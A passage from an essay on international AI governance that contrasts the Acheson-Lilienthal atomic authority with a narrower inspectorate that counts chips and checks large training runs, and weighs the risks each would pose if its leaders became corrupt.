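The narrower the body's task, the less its members would risk by making it hard to leave. The authority that Acheson and Lilienthal planned would have owned mines and plants, so corrupt leaders could have done great damage. An inspectorate that counts chips, checks large training runs and publishes what it finds could not seize much if its leaders became corrupt. It also could not stop a powerful country determined to race. Other governments would have to decide how to respond, and voters in democracies could hold them responsible for the decision.
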